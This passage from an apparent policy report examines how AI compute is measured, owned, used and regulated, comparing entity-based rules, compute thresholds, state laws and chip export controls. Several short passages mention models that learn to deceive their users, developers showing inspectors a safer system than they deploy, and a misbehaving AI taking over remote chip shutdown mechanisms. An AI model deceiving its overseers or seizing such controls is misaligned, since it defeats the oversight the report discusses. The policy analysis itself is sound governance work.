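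Investment is also only a stand-in for computing capacity, used because few projects publish how many chips they have. A dollar buys more building where construction is cheap, and a large customer may get a discount on chips. Many projects reported no investment value. The data on China are especially incomplete because some governments deliberately under-report their computing projects, so the 5% for Chinese operators is probably too low.

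A country's total also depends on whether planned projects are counted. Air Street Press tracks about 2 million of Nvidia's recent Grace-Blackwell chips. By July 2026, operators had deployed only about 100,000 of them and were installing some 309,000, while the other 1.66 million had only been announced. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN has announced up to 600,000, which would put the country near the top of any ranking that included announced chips. Announcements are also increasing quickly. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects, recorded more infrastructure announcements in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, the year Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data.

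### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, counts computing power directly. It estimates how many AI chips each large company has bought, using sales figures, company accounts and analysts' reports. To add up different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak speed of the chip}}{\text{peak speed of an H100}}$$

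Speed here means the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100s. Chips rarely reach peak speed in real work, so two companies with the same total may not get the same amount of computing done.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). In China, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of computing power, at least by rated speed.

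The Chinese figure leaves out chips smuggled in despite US export controls and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. By one estimate, smugglers brought in more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. Even if they were all H100s, 100,000 chips would be about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Rented compute could matter more, but Epoch AI gives no figure for it.

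The Oxford and Epoch AI figures give very different impressions of China:

| Rule | What the researchers counted | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 132 cloud regions with AI chips, end of 2024 | 20% | 17% |
| Operator | The same 132 regions | 66% | 30% |
| Owner | Computing power, end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% |

The drop from 30% to 5% in Chinese companies' share is probably mostly due to the change in measure, since the first figure counts cloud regions and the second measures computing power. Chinese regions tend to have older chips and perhaps fewer of them, so the figures don't show that Chinese companies operate 30% of the world's compute but own only 5% of it. The American share by location also changes with the measure. The United States has 20% of cloud regions in the table, but Synergy Research Group, a market research company, put its share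 of the world's hyperscale data-centre capacity at 54% in 2025.

Ownership figures also don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI excludes location from its ownership data, and American cloud companies often build abroad. Some of Google's quarter of the world's compute could be in Finland or Singapore without changing the ownership figures.

### Who uses them

Cloud companies rent out much of the compute they own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much compute five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025, whether or not they owned it.

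| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. An ownership count would put both companies near zero, even though together they were using more than twice as much compute as all Chinese companies owned. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are especially wide because nobody outside the two companies knows how they divide their chips between frontier AI and other work, such as choosing what people see on Instagram.

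The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the compute running at the end of 2025 at around 16 million, assuming a chip takes about three months to go from sale to operation. By these estimates, the five developers used 38% of it. A regulator who watched only the best-known AI companies would miss most of the world's AI compute, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the total.

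The user of compute can also change much faster than its location or owner. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, from xAI, now part of SpaceX. No chip had to move, and the owner stayed the same. Both companies are American, so the deal changed no national total. If the tenant had been French, France would have gained about 300,000 H100-equivalents under the user rule and nothing under the other four.

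Assigning compute to the developers that use it still doesn't show which countries benefit. OpenAI, for example, spent roughly half of its 2025 compute serving about a billion people around the world. Trade figures give a rough idea of who buys computing from abroad, although they cover all cloud services, not only AI. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. In 2023, high-income countries bought 84% of American exports of these services, upper-middle-income countries 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2% and low-income countries close to none. Poor countries therefore do not seem to make up for their lack of data centres by renting compute from abroad.

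Renting chips abroad can be inconvenient. The NZ Herald article describes Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages on rented chips outside the continent. Its staff do most of their work in the morning, when American programmers are asleep and the connection is faster.

### How much compute the United States could claim authority over

Richardson and colleagues asked which governments could claim legal authority over a data centre. They call the basis for such a claim a jurisdictional hook. Under the territorial principle, a state can claim authority over what happens within its borders. Under the nationality principle, it can claim authority over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Malaysia therefore has a hook for every data centre in Johor, and the United States has one for any that an American company runs.

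The team made a rough sum of how far the two principles might reach for the United States. It is best read as an illustration. If 54% of the world's capacity is on American soil, and American companies operate 48% of the rest, then the United States has some hook in

$$0.54 + (0.46 \times 0.48) \approx 0.76$$

or about 76% of it. Using the 56% for AI projects instead of the 48% gives about 80%.

Strictly, the two percentages can be multiplied only if the 48% is a share of the same capacity that makes up the other 46%, which it is not. Synergy's figure covers the capacity of hyperscale data centres in 2025, most of which was not built for AI. The 48% is a share of dollars in a 2024 sample that includes government supercomputers and buildings that may never open.

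The missing data could also change the answer substantially in either direction. If American companies operated all the unidentified projects, their share of the value outside the United States would be 84% and their total share would be 93%. If instead the team had missed $180 billion of Chinese-run projects in China, the American share outside the United States would fall from 48% to 32%, and the total share to 69%. American companies would operate a large part of the world's compute in either case, but 76% is much too precise.

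The sum also links foreign data centres to the United States only through their operators, which the team defined as companies that run a data centre or provide cloud services there. It would therefore leave out the imaginary data centre in Johor, where a Singaporean company does both, even though an American firm owns the chips. Counting by GPU vendor would include far more, because an American company designed the GPUs in every AI project where Richardson and colleagues could identify them. They consider export controls on those chips the only source of American influence that extends further than the operators.

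### Why a legal claim is not control

More than one government can have a claim to the same data centre. By a rough estimate, the United States has a claim to 76% of the world's compute, while other countries have a territorial claim to the 46% within their borders. These add up to 122% because the United States and the host countries both have a claim to the data centres that American companies run abroad. The 76% therefore can't be used like a market share to work out how much is left for other countries.

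A hook may also give a government less power than it wants. The United States and China have laws that can make their companies hand over data wherever they store it. An investigator could use such a law to get a customer's files from a server in Frankfurt. But the law wouldn't necessarily let the government order the operator to limit how many chips that customer rents, or to stop a training run, which is what most proposals for governing AI through compute would require.

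A valid order still has to be carried out, and Richardson and colleagues say that control depends on a government's power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and agreements with other countries. This was fairly simple for the June order against Anthropic, which is based in the United States. But if an American company had a data centre in Germany, Washington could order it to cut off a customer while a German court ordered it to keep serving that customer. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate such claims with the host country, as it has done over access to data.

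The host country's control is not secure either. Some governments are trying to limit foreign operators. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, for example, sets four tiers of European ownership and location for sensitive computing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI sovereignty are you buying*. A government hosting a foreign company can still seize the building or cut off its electricity. But an operator that manages the software from abroad may be able to lock everyone out first, leaving the government with chips it could not easily use.

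## What is gained and lost by taking the firm as the unit?

If the foreign operator of a data centre can lock the host government out of it, officials need to know how that company behaves as well as where the data centre is. For similar reasons, some lawyers and policy researchers favour entity-based regulation, which starts from the company. Model-based rules instead apply to any model with certain technical features, and use-based rules apply to anyone who uses AI for certain purposes.

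Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make a detailed case for starting from the company. Ball later joined the White House's science and technology office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their proposal covers only frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models. They begin with what they think is wrong with the alternatives.

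### Why compute thresholds decay

Model-based laws usually pick out powerful models by training compute, the total number of mathematical operations that go into training one. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ poses a systemic risk, so it would cover this one. The threshold of 10²⁶ in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked, would not have.

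A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and the data centre's operator may be able to check it. But as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for its risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws need such proxies, but object that this one gets worse over time, in two directions.

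Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's level each year. What takes 10²⁶ operations now will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A threshold of 10²⁶ will miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper, so more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, and the same threshold will cover some companies that are far behind the frontier.

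California's legislators tried to address both problems in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed. The May version covered models above 10²⁶ operations and, to avoid missing other capable models, any likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and excluded cheaper models by requiring that a model both exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

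In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that "reasons" at length before it answers. Its performance depends partly on inference compute, the computing power it uses while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Other developers soon released similar models.

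Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that regulators lose two advantages when progress no longer comes mostly from ever larger training runs. Before, they could roughly predict what a new model would be able to do, and they could find its developer by looking for large purchases of chips. Caputo wrote when leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their biggest runs, but the argument requires only that other sources of progress have become important too, not that larger runs have stopped improving models.

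Counting training compute has also become harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include failed runs, or the computing used to produce artificial training data. If a model keeps learning after its release, it is also unclear whether everything it does from then on counts as training. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but two states might settle them differently, and a company would have good reason to argue for whichever method kept it under the threshold.

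Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) are less dismissive of training compute in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the governor's request. They would not use it alone, but they think it may work as a cheap first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. This is probably its best use, since a crude filter does less harm if regulators have other ways to find the developers it misses.

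A law could instead refer directly to dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would backfire for now, because a developer could avoid being covered by not looking for them in its models.

### The trouble with regulating uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a use-based rule is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered in early 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan, insurance or another important service. A company might have needed an impact assessment just to post a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees it. The bill would have burdened a huge number of businesses that know little about how a model works, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the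 United States.

This is partly an argument against one broadly drafted bill. A legislature could write a much narrower rule, for instance on automated loan decisions. But they also argue that some dangers arise during training, where users can neither see nor fix them, as when a model learns to deceive people and may then deceive its own users.

Other harms depend mostly on how the AI is used. In the earlier example of a chatbot that gives a patient in São Paulo the wrong dose, a health regulator with rules for medical apps is better placed to help than an office that supervises frontier developers.

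### Risk that no single model contains

Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for the firm is that a developer's whole conduct creates risk. A company might guard an important algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign government, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a skilled autonomous agent and a weaker model with dangerous biological knowledge, each fairly harmless by itself. Testing either model alone would miss what they can do together.

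The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also began inside a developer, in OpenAI's own testing, so neither national statistics nor chip counts would have shown it.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, also wants outsiders to assess companies as well as their AI systems. In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, he notes that outside scrutiny tends to begin when a launch is near. If a developer keeps its best model for itself and uses it to build the next one, there may be no launch to prompt a review. Companies also change less often than their systems. By Brundage's count, no leading developer had publicly revised its main safety policy more than four times, while each had launched more systems than that in the same period and had often changed them many times.

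Brundage calls another difficulty "the Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. An AI developer under pressure could similarly show inspectors a safer system than the one it uses. Further tests of that system wouldn't expose the trick, but internal documents or interviews with engineers might. Brundage would still keep some testing, because it is hard to tell whether a company follows its policies without sometimes checking what it has built.

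Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than medicine, because developers keep running, changing and guarding their models after release. Bad management can make a bank's safe product risky overnight, so American regulators largely supervise the bank. A drug doesn't usually become riskier because of something its maker does after it reaches the pharmacy, so regulators approve each drug. The comparison with banking works for a model that stays on the developer's servers. But if the developer has published the weights, people can keep using their copies whatever the company does next, so the model is more like a drug.

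Banking also shows how rules for companies can fail. Bommasani and colleagues cite the stricter supervision that American law applies to banks with at least $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion at the end of 2022, yet the government treated its collapse a few months later as a danger to the whole system. As Crockett warned about banks, supervisors who examine institutions one at a time can also miss a pressure that acts on all of them. If every frontier developer shortens its safety tests because its rivals have done so, each company's inspector may see only a local decision with a plausible excuse.

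### What the laws in force use as a trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's rules would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and the duties could range from simple disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power plants. One practical advantage is that a company could report at fixed intervals on everything it is developing, so nobody would have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one.

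California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both combine a test of the model with a test of the company. The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are nearly identical:

- A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
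- A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a new model and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers cybersecurity, internal governance and its own use of its models. It normally has to send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that internal use. The duties are therefore largely about the company, even though a model determines which companies have them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step.

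Both states moved towards covering fewer companies. New York first defined large developers by compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and switched to revenue in the 2026 amendment. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators there raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. A state department will instead recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, so the compute threshold of 10²⁶ will grow more outdated until the legislature changes it.

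These four imaginary developers show where the tests differ. None has affiliates, and their spending stays the same from year to year.

| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue | AI research spending | California and New York | $1 billion trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established laboratory | 5 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $15 billion | Full duties | Covered |
| Laboratory with no products | 2 × 10²⁶ | None | $2 billion | Basic duties | Covered |
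| Supermarket chain with an AI team | 10²³ | $100 billion | $50 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Small laboratory with efficient methods | 3 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | $200 million | Not covered | Not covered |

Bommasani and colleagues called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable", partly because they could cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying AI out. Both designs avoid this problem, as the supermarket chain shows, because they also depend on how much AI work a company does.

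The laboratory with no products is a bigger worry. It would have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a report on a model it never released. It also wouldn't need a safety framework or have to send the state any summaries, however heavily it used that model internally. Yet hidden internal use is one of the main reasons to regulate companies. Spending is a better trigger than revenue because a developer spends money long before it sells anything.

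New York's penalties are also small. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. For the established laboratory in the table, $3 million is 0.015% of revenue, whereas the EU can fine it up to 3%.

Both states define a serious incident narrowly. If an AI agent carried out a cyberattack that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, the developer would probably have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

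### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 names the firms it covers, so thresholds don't matter for it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised four layers of protection for frontier models: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary but "morally binding", according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

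Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The accord goes further on audits than California does, because legislators there dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53. But a promise is easier to abandon than a law, and an auditor may hesitate to criticise the company that hired it.

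A list of names is hard to evade, but it covers only the companies that agreed to sign. It includes Nvidia, which mainly designs chips, but not Amazon or Microsoft. The list can also go out of date. In September the sixth signatory was xAI, but by December it was xAI's parent company, SpaceX, so the board that has to oversee the safety of xAI's models is presumably now SpaceX's.

### Split companies, small companies and foreign ones

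A threshold gives companies a reason to reorganise to stay below it. Toner and Fist, who helped run workshops on how to define frontier AI, recall that when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, many customers broke large payments into smaller ones. An AI company that spends $2.4 billion on research could try the same by dividing the work among three subsidiaries that spend $800 million each.

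Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with firms that use separate companies to avoid rules. Banking regulators, for example, use common-control tests, which treat companies with the same controller as one. With so few frontier developers, any such attempt would also be obvious. California and New York both count affiliates' revenue together, and New York's definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert, which should cover two companies that each do half of a training run. The reply is convincing for subsidiaries.

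Small developers are harder to deal with. Bommasani and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so the company's yearly spending was much higher. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula above therefore gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold, which shows that a strong model can fall far below a compute threshold.

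The trends that weaken compute thresholds could also weaken a spending trigger. If large developers only shift their effort from training to reasoning, the trigger still works, because they still spend billions on research. But if dangerous abilities become cheap, the small laboratory in the table will be able to build them for $200 million, and neither test will cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for that case, beyond making critical infrastructure harder to attack. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

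A regulator may have legal authority over a foreign developer but be unable to enforce it. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so it could cover a Chinese company with users there. But if that company has no staff or assets in the United States, New York would struggle to collect a fine. Taking the firm as the unit makes foreign developers harder to regulate, because judging a company's conduct requires more access than judging its product. American officials can download a Chinese model and test it, but they can't learn from those tests whether its developer vets employees or what it does with the models it hasn't released.

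### Where a developer ends

Common-control tests identify a developer's subsidiaries, but its most important ties may be contracts with other companies. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from Amazon, Google and xAI, which all build their own models. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that companies do a task themselves when directing employees is cheaper than finding and bargaining with outsiders. On this view, a company includes the work it directs but not the work it contracts out. This sensibly explains why a developer rents chips, but it means that part of the conduct Ball and Ramakrishnan want to regulate lies outside the developer. For example, an inspector checking who has physical access to Anthropic's model weights will probably have to ask its cloud suppliers too.

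The same problem arises with workers. Bommasani and colleagues ask whether legal protection for whistleblowers should extend to contractors. A contract worker who checks a model's answers all day may notice a danger before any employee does.

California and New York define an affiliate as a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. They don't say how large a shareholding amounts to control, but US bank regulators do. Under a 2020 Federal Reserve rule, an investor with 25% of a class of voting shares has control. An investor with between 15% and 25% is presumed to have control if its business with the company makes up at least 2% of the company's revenue or expenses.

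Suppose a cloud company owns 16% of a developer's voting shares and supplies computing that makes up 40% of the developer's costs. A regulator who borrowed the banking test would presume that the cloud company controls the developer, and would count the cloud company's revenue towards the $500 million. The laboratory with no products would therefore come under the full rules if it had such an investor. But the investor could probably avoid the presumption by taking non-voting shares. A developer with two such investors would belong to two competing corporate groups, and each could say that the other was responsible for the developer's safety.

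New York will collect some information about who owns large developers. Privately held developers must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but publicly traded ones must name only owners of at least 50%, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Federal law already requires most holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to identify themselves, which narrows the gap.

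The Argentine economist Cecilia Rikap thinks a focus on ownership misses much of the power of large technology companies. *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021) describes "intellectual monopolies", companies whose lasting hold on knowledge and data lets them direct, and profit from, production they do not own. The leading company divides research among universities, start-ups and suppliers. Because each partner knows only its own piece, only the leading company can put the pieces together, and it protects the result with patents or secrecy. The profits pay for its next round of research, which makes it harder for the partners to catch up. This resembles Marini's account of dependence, but between formally independent organisations rather than nations.

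Part of Rikap's evidence is that large technology companies co-author scientific papers with many outside organisations but share ownership of very few patents. This fits the theory, but it also fits an ordinary bargain in which academics want publications and companies want patents. A better test of control would be whether the partners can leave. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft for computing power, but it and Anthropic now each have several suppliers. This makes it harder for any one supplier to control them, though both still depend on a small group of companies for computing power, which they can't do without.

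If Rikap is right, the unit of analysis should be the leading company together with the organisations whose work it plans. Regulators would still have to act against individual companies, since a court can't fine a network. They could begin by finding out which contracts matter. On New York's disclosure form, developers must state who owns them, but not who supplies their computing power or whether a supplier can cut them off. The new state office that will run the scheme can add reporting requirements, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it may be able to ask for this information without a new law.

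## What is gained and lost by governing the compute supply chain?

OpenAI and Anthropic rely on a handful of companies for computing power, and those companies rely on even fewer for their chips. A government that wants influence over AI can therefore start with the suppliers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made the founding case for this approach. Its nineteen authors, five of them at OpenAI, disagreed about which of the policies it describes, if any, would be desirable.

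An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are so easy to copy that a government can do little to control them once they are published. In the 1970s, for example, American officials tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Nobody can copy a chip that way, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern.

### Four properties of compute

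Compute is detectable because large clusters take up a lot of space and electricity. A standard unit of eight H100s draws about 10.2 kilowatts. Amazon had announced a cluster of 20,000, which would therefore need

$$\frac{20{,}000}{8} \times 10.2 = 25{,}500 \text{ kilowatts}$$

or about 25 megawatts, before any power for cooling. The owner of such a cluster needs permits and a grid connection, and the building can cover several football fields. But a satellite picture of it doesn't show whether the machines inside are training a model or hosting websites.

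Compute is also excludable. A chip that is busy with one customer's work can't do another's at once, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect either customer. The third property, quantifiability, means officials can count chips and look up how fast each type is, though they have no similar way to measure a research team's talent.

The fourth is the concentration of the supply chain. Very few companies can carry out some steps, and newcomers can't easily join them. The machines that print the finest circuits, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

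Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

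The ratings are the team's own judgements from early 2024, and some may not last. Chips will always be physical objects, but the paper acknowledges that the concentration of suppliers could change. Detectability depends on scale, since a cluster of a few hundred chips is easy to hide among ordinary servers.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

The paper describes three things a government could do with these properties. One is to find out who is building what, which it calls visibility. Governments could require cloud companies to check the identity of their largest customers, as banks do, and to report very large training runs. They could also keep an international register of AI chips. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, went some way towards this by making companies report the location and size of their large clusters.

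Allocation means changing who gets compute. A government could give cheap access to researchers working on safety or public health, or several countries could pool their chips in a joint project. A government could also slow AI development by making compute scarcer.

The enforcement proposals are the most inventive and the furthest from use. A chip could carry a digital licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. Chips could also be designed to exchange data quickly only with a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could join thousands of them into a training cluster. For the riskiest training runs, several parties might each have to give approval before the run starts, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues call this idea speculative, and warn that criminals or a misbehaving AI system could take over any mechanism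 that switches chips off remotely.

Cloud companies could enforce rules without new chips by refusing large amounts of compute to any developer that hasn't passed a safety audit. This is probably the most practical of the proposals. It wouldn't affect developers that own their chips, and it would work badly on models that need little compute, for the same reasons that thresholds for training compute go out of date.

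In practice, governments have mostly used the supply chain for a cruder kind of allocation, which is to stop chips from reaching a rival.

### Who holds the chokepoints

AI chips pass through several chokepoints in their supply chain. A chokepoint is a step that only a few suppliers can carry out, so whoever controls it can cut others off.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share | Governments with authority |
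| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML | All | Netherlands, and the United States through American technology |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | About 90% of contract production (2020) | Taiwan, and the United States through American technology |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 90% | The same |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all, between them | South Korea and the United States |
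| Design of data-centre GPUs | Nvidia | More than 90% (2021–2023) | United States |
| Rare-earth refining | Chinese companies | About 90% | China |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. The figures for ASML, fabrication and Nvidia come from Sastry and colleagues, and the packaging figure comes from Akimitsu's 2026 study. The figures for memory and rare earths are common industry estimates.

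The older figures for Nvidia and TSMC are easy to misread. Nvidia's share covers only GPUs. Its share of all AI chips must be well below 90%, because Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and designs many of its own chips. TSMC's figure covers chips it makes for other companies at 10 nanometres or below, which was close to the cutting edge in 2020 but no longer is. ASML still has its monopoly.

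China also has leverage, as the last row shows. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are used in the strong magnets in motors, including the motors in chipmaking machines. In October 2025, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. The US government had just extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Within weeks, the two governments agreed a truce and suspended both measures. It is hard to know which threat contributed more to the truce, but each side could evidently do the other enough damage to make a deal worthwhile.

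### How hubs become weapons

Few of the companies in the table set out to give their governments power over other countries, but Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how this can happen anyway. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, whereas many economists and diplomats had expected mutual dependence to spread power around. Newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, a service gets more useful as more people join it, and the busiest companies learn fastest. Once the hubs exist, it is hard to leave them unless everyone else leaves too.

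Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. Banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system from one New York bank. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries.

A state can use a hub like this to watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut someone out, which they call the chokepoint effect. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American pressure, the EU had SWIFT cut off Iranian banks.

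The state needs both physical or legal authority over the hub and laws and agencies that let it use that authority. Farrell and Newman thought the United States met both conditions for payments as long as its allies agreed. On the internet, it could watch traffic but had no legal means of making companies cut other countries off. The June 2026 order against Anthropic suggests that the United States now has such means, at least for AI models.

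A chokepoint in the compute supply chain gives leverage only to a state with authority over it. Malaysia has thousands of advanced chips on its territory but can't tell Nvidia whom to supply. Market share is also a poor guide to a state's power over the chain. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which has no competitor, but Reuters reported in 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed the sale of an extreme-ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer in 2018, then did not renew the licence after American pressure. ASML never shipped the machine. The United States could press so hard partly because the machines contain American technology.

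Under its "foreign direct product" rules, the United States can also apply its export controls to items made abroad if the maker used certain American software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such equipment, so the rules can cover the advanced chips TSMC makes in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, extended the rules in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*.

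An analyst who chooses the supply chain to avoid focusing on the state still needs the state to explain who can use the chain. The state's power over the chain depends on which companies it can give orders to, and has little to do with the data centres and researchers counted in national rankings.

### American chip controls, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for sending advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The requirement depended on where the goods were going, so a company that wanted to ship Nvidia's A100 to Shanghai needed a licence and was unlikely to get one. Nvidia responded by making slightly weaker versions for the Chinese market, and a year later the Commerce Department tightened the limits to cover those too.

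The 2023 changes also added a second test, based on where the buyer is headquartered. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), since 17 November 2023 a supplier has needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the buyer is located, so selling to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia also requires a licence.

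The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in its last days. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have sorted the world into tiers with different access to chips and controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Because the rule had restated parts of the 2023 headquarters test, suppliers were left unsure whether that test still applied. Quartz (2026) describes the resulting question of whether Chinese companies had used the confusion to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in places like Malaysia. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the test had been in force all along.

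Meanwhile, the rules for China itself had become looser. A regulation in the Federal Register (2026) ended the presumption that Commerce would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips going from the United States to users in China. From 15 January, it would look at each application separately. There were conditions:

- An American laboratory with no stake in the deal has to test the chips before they leave.
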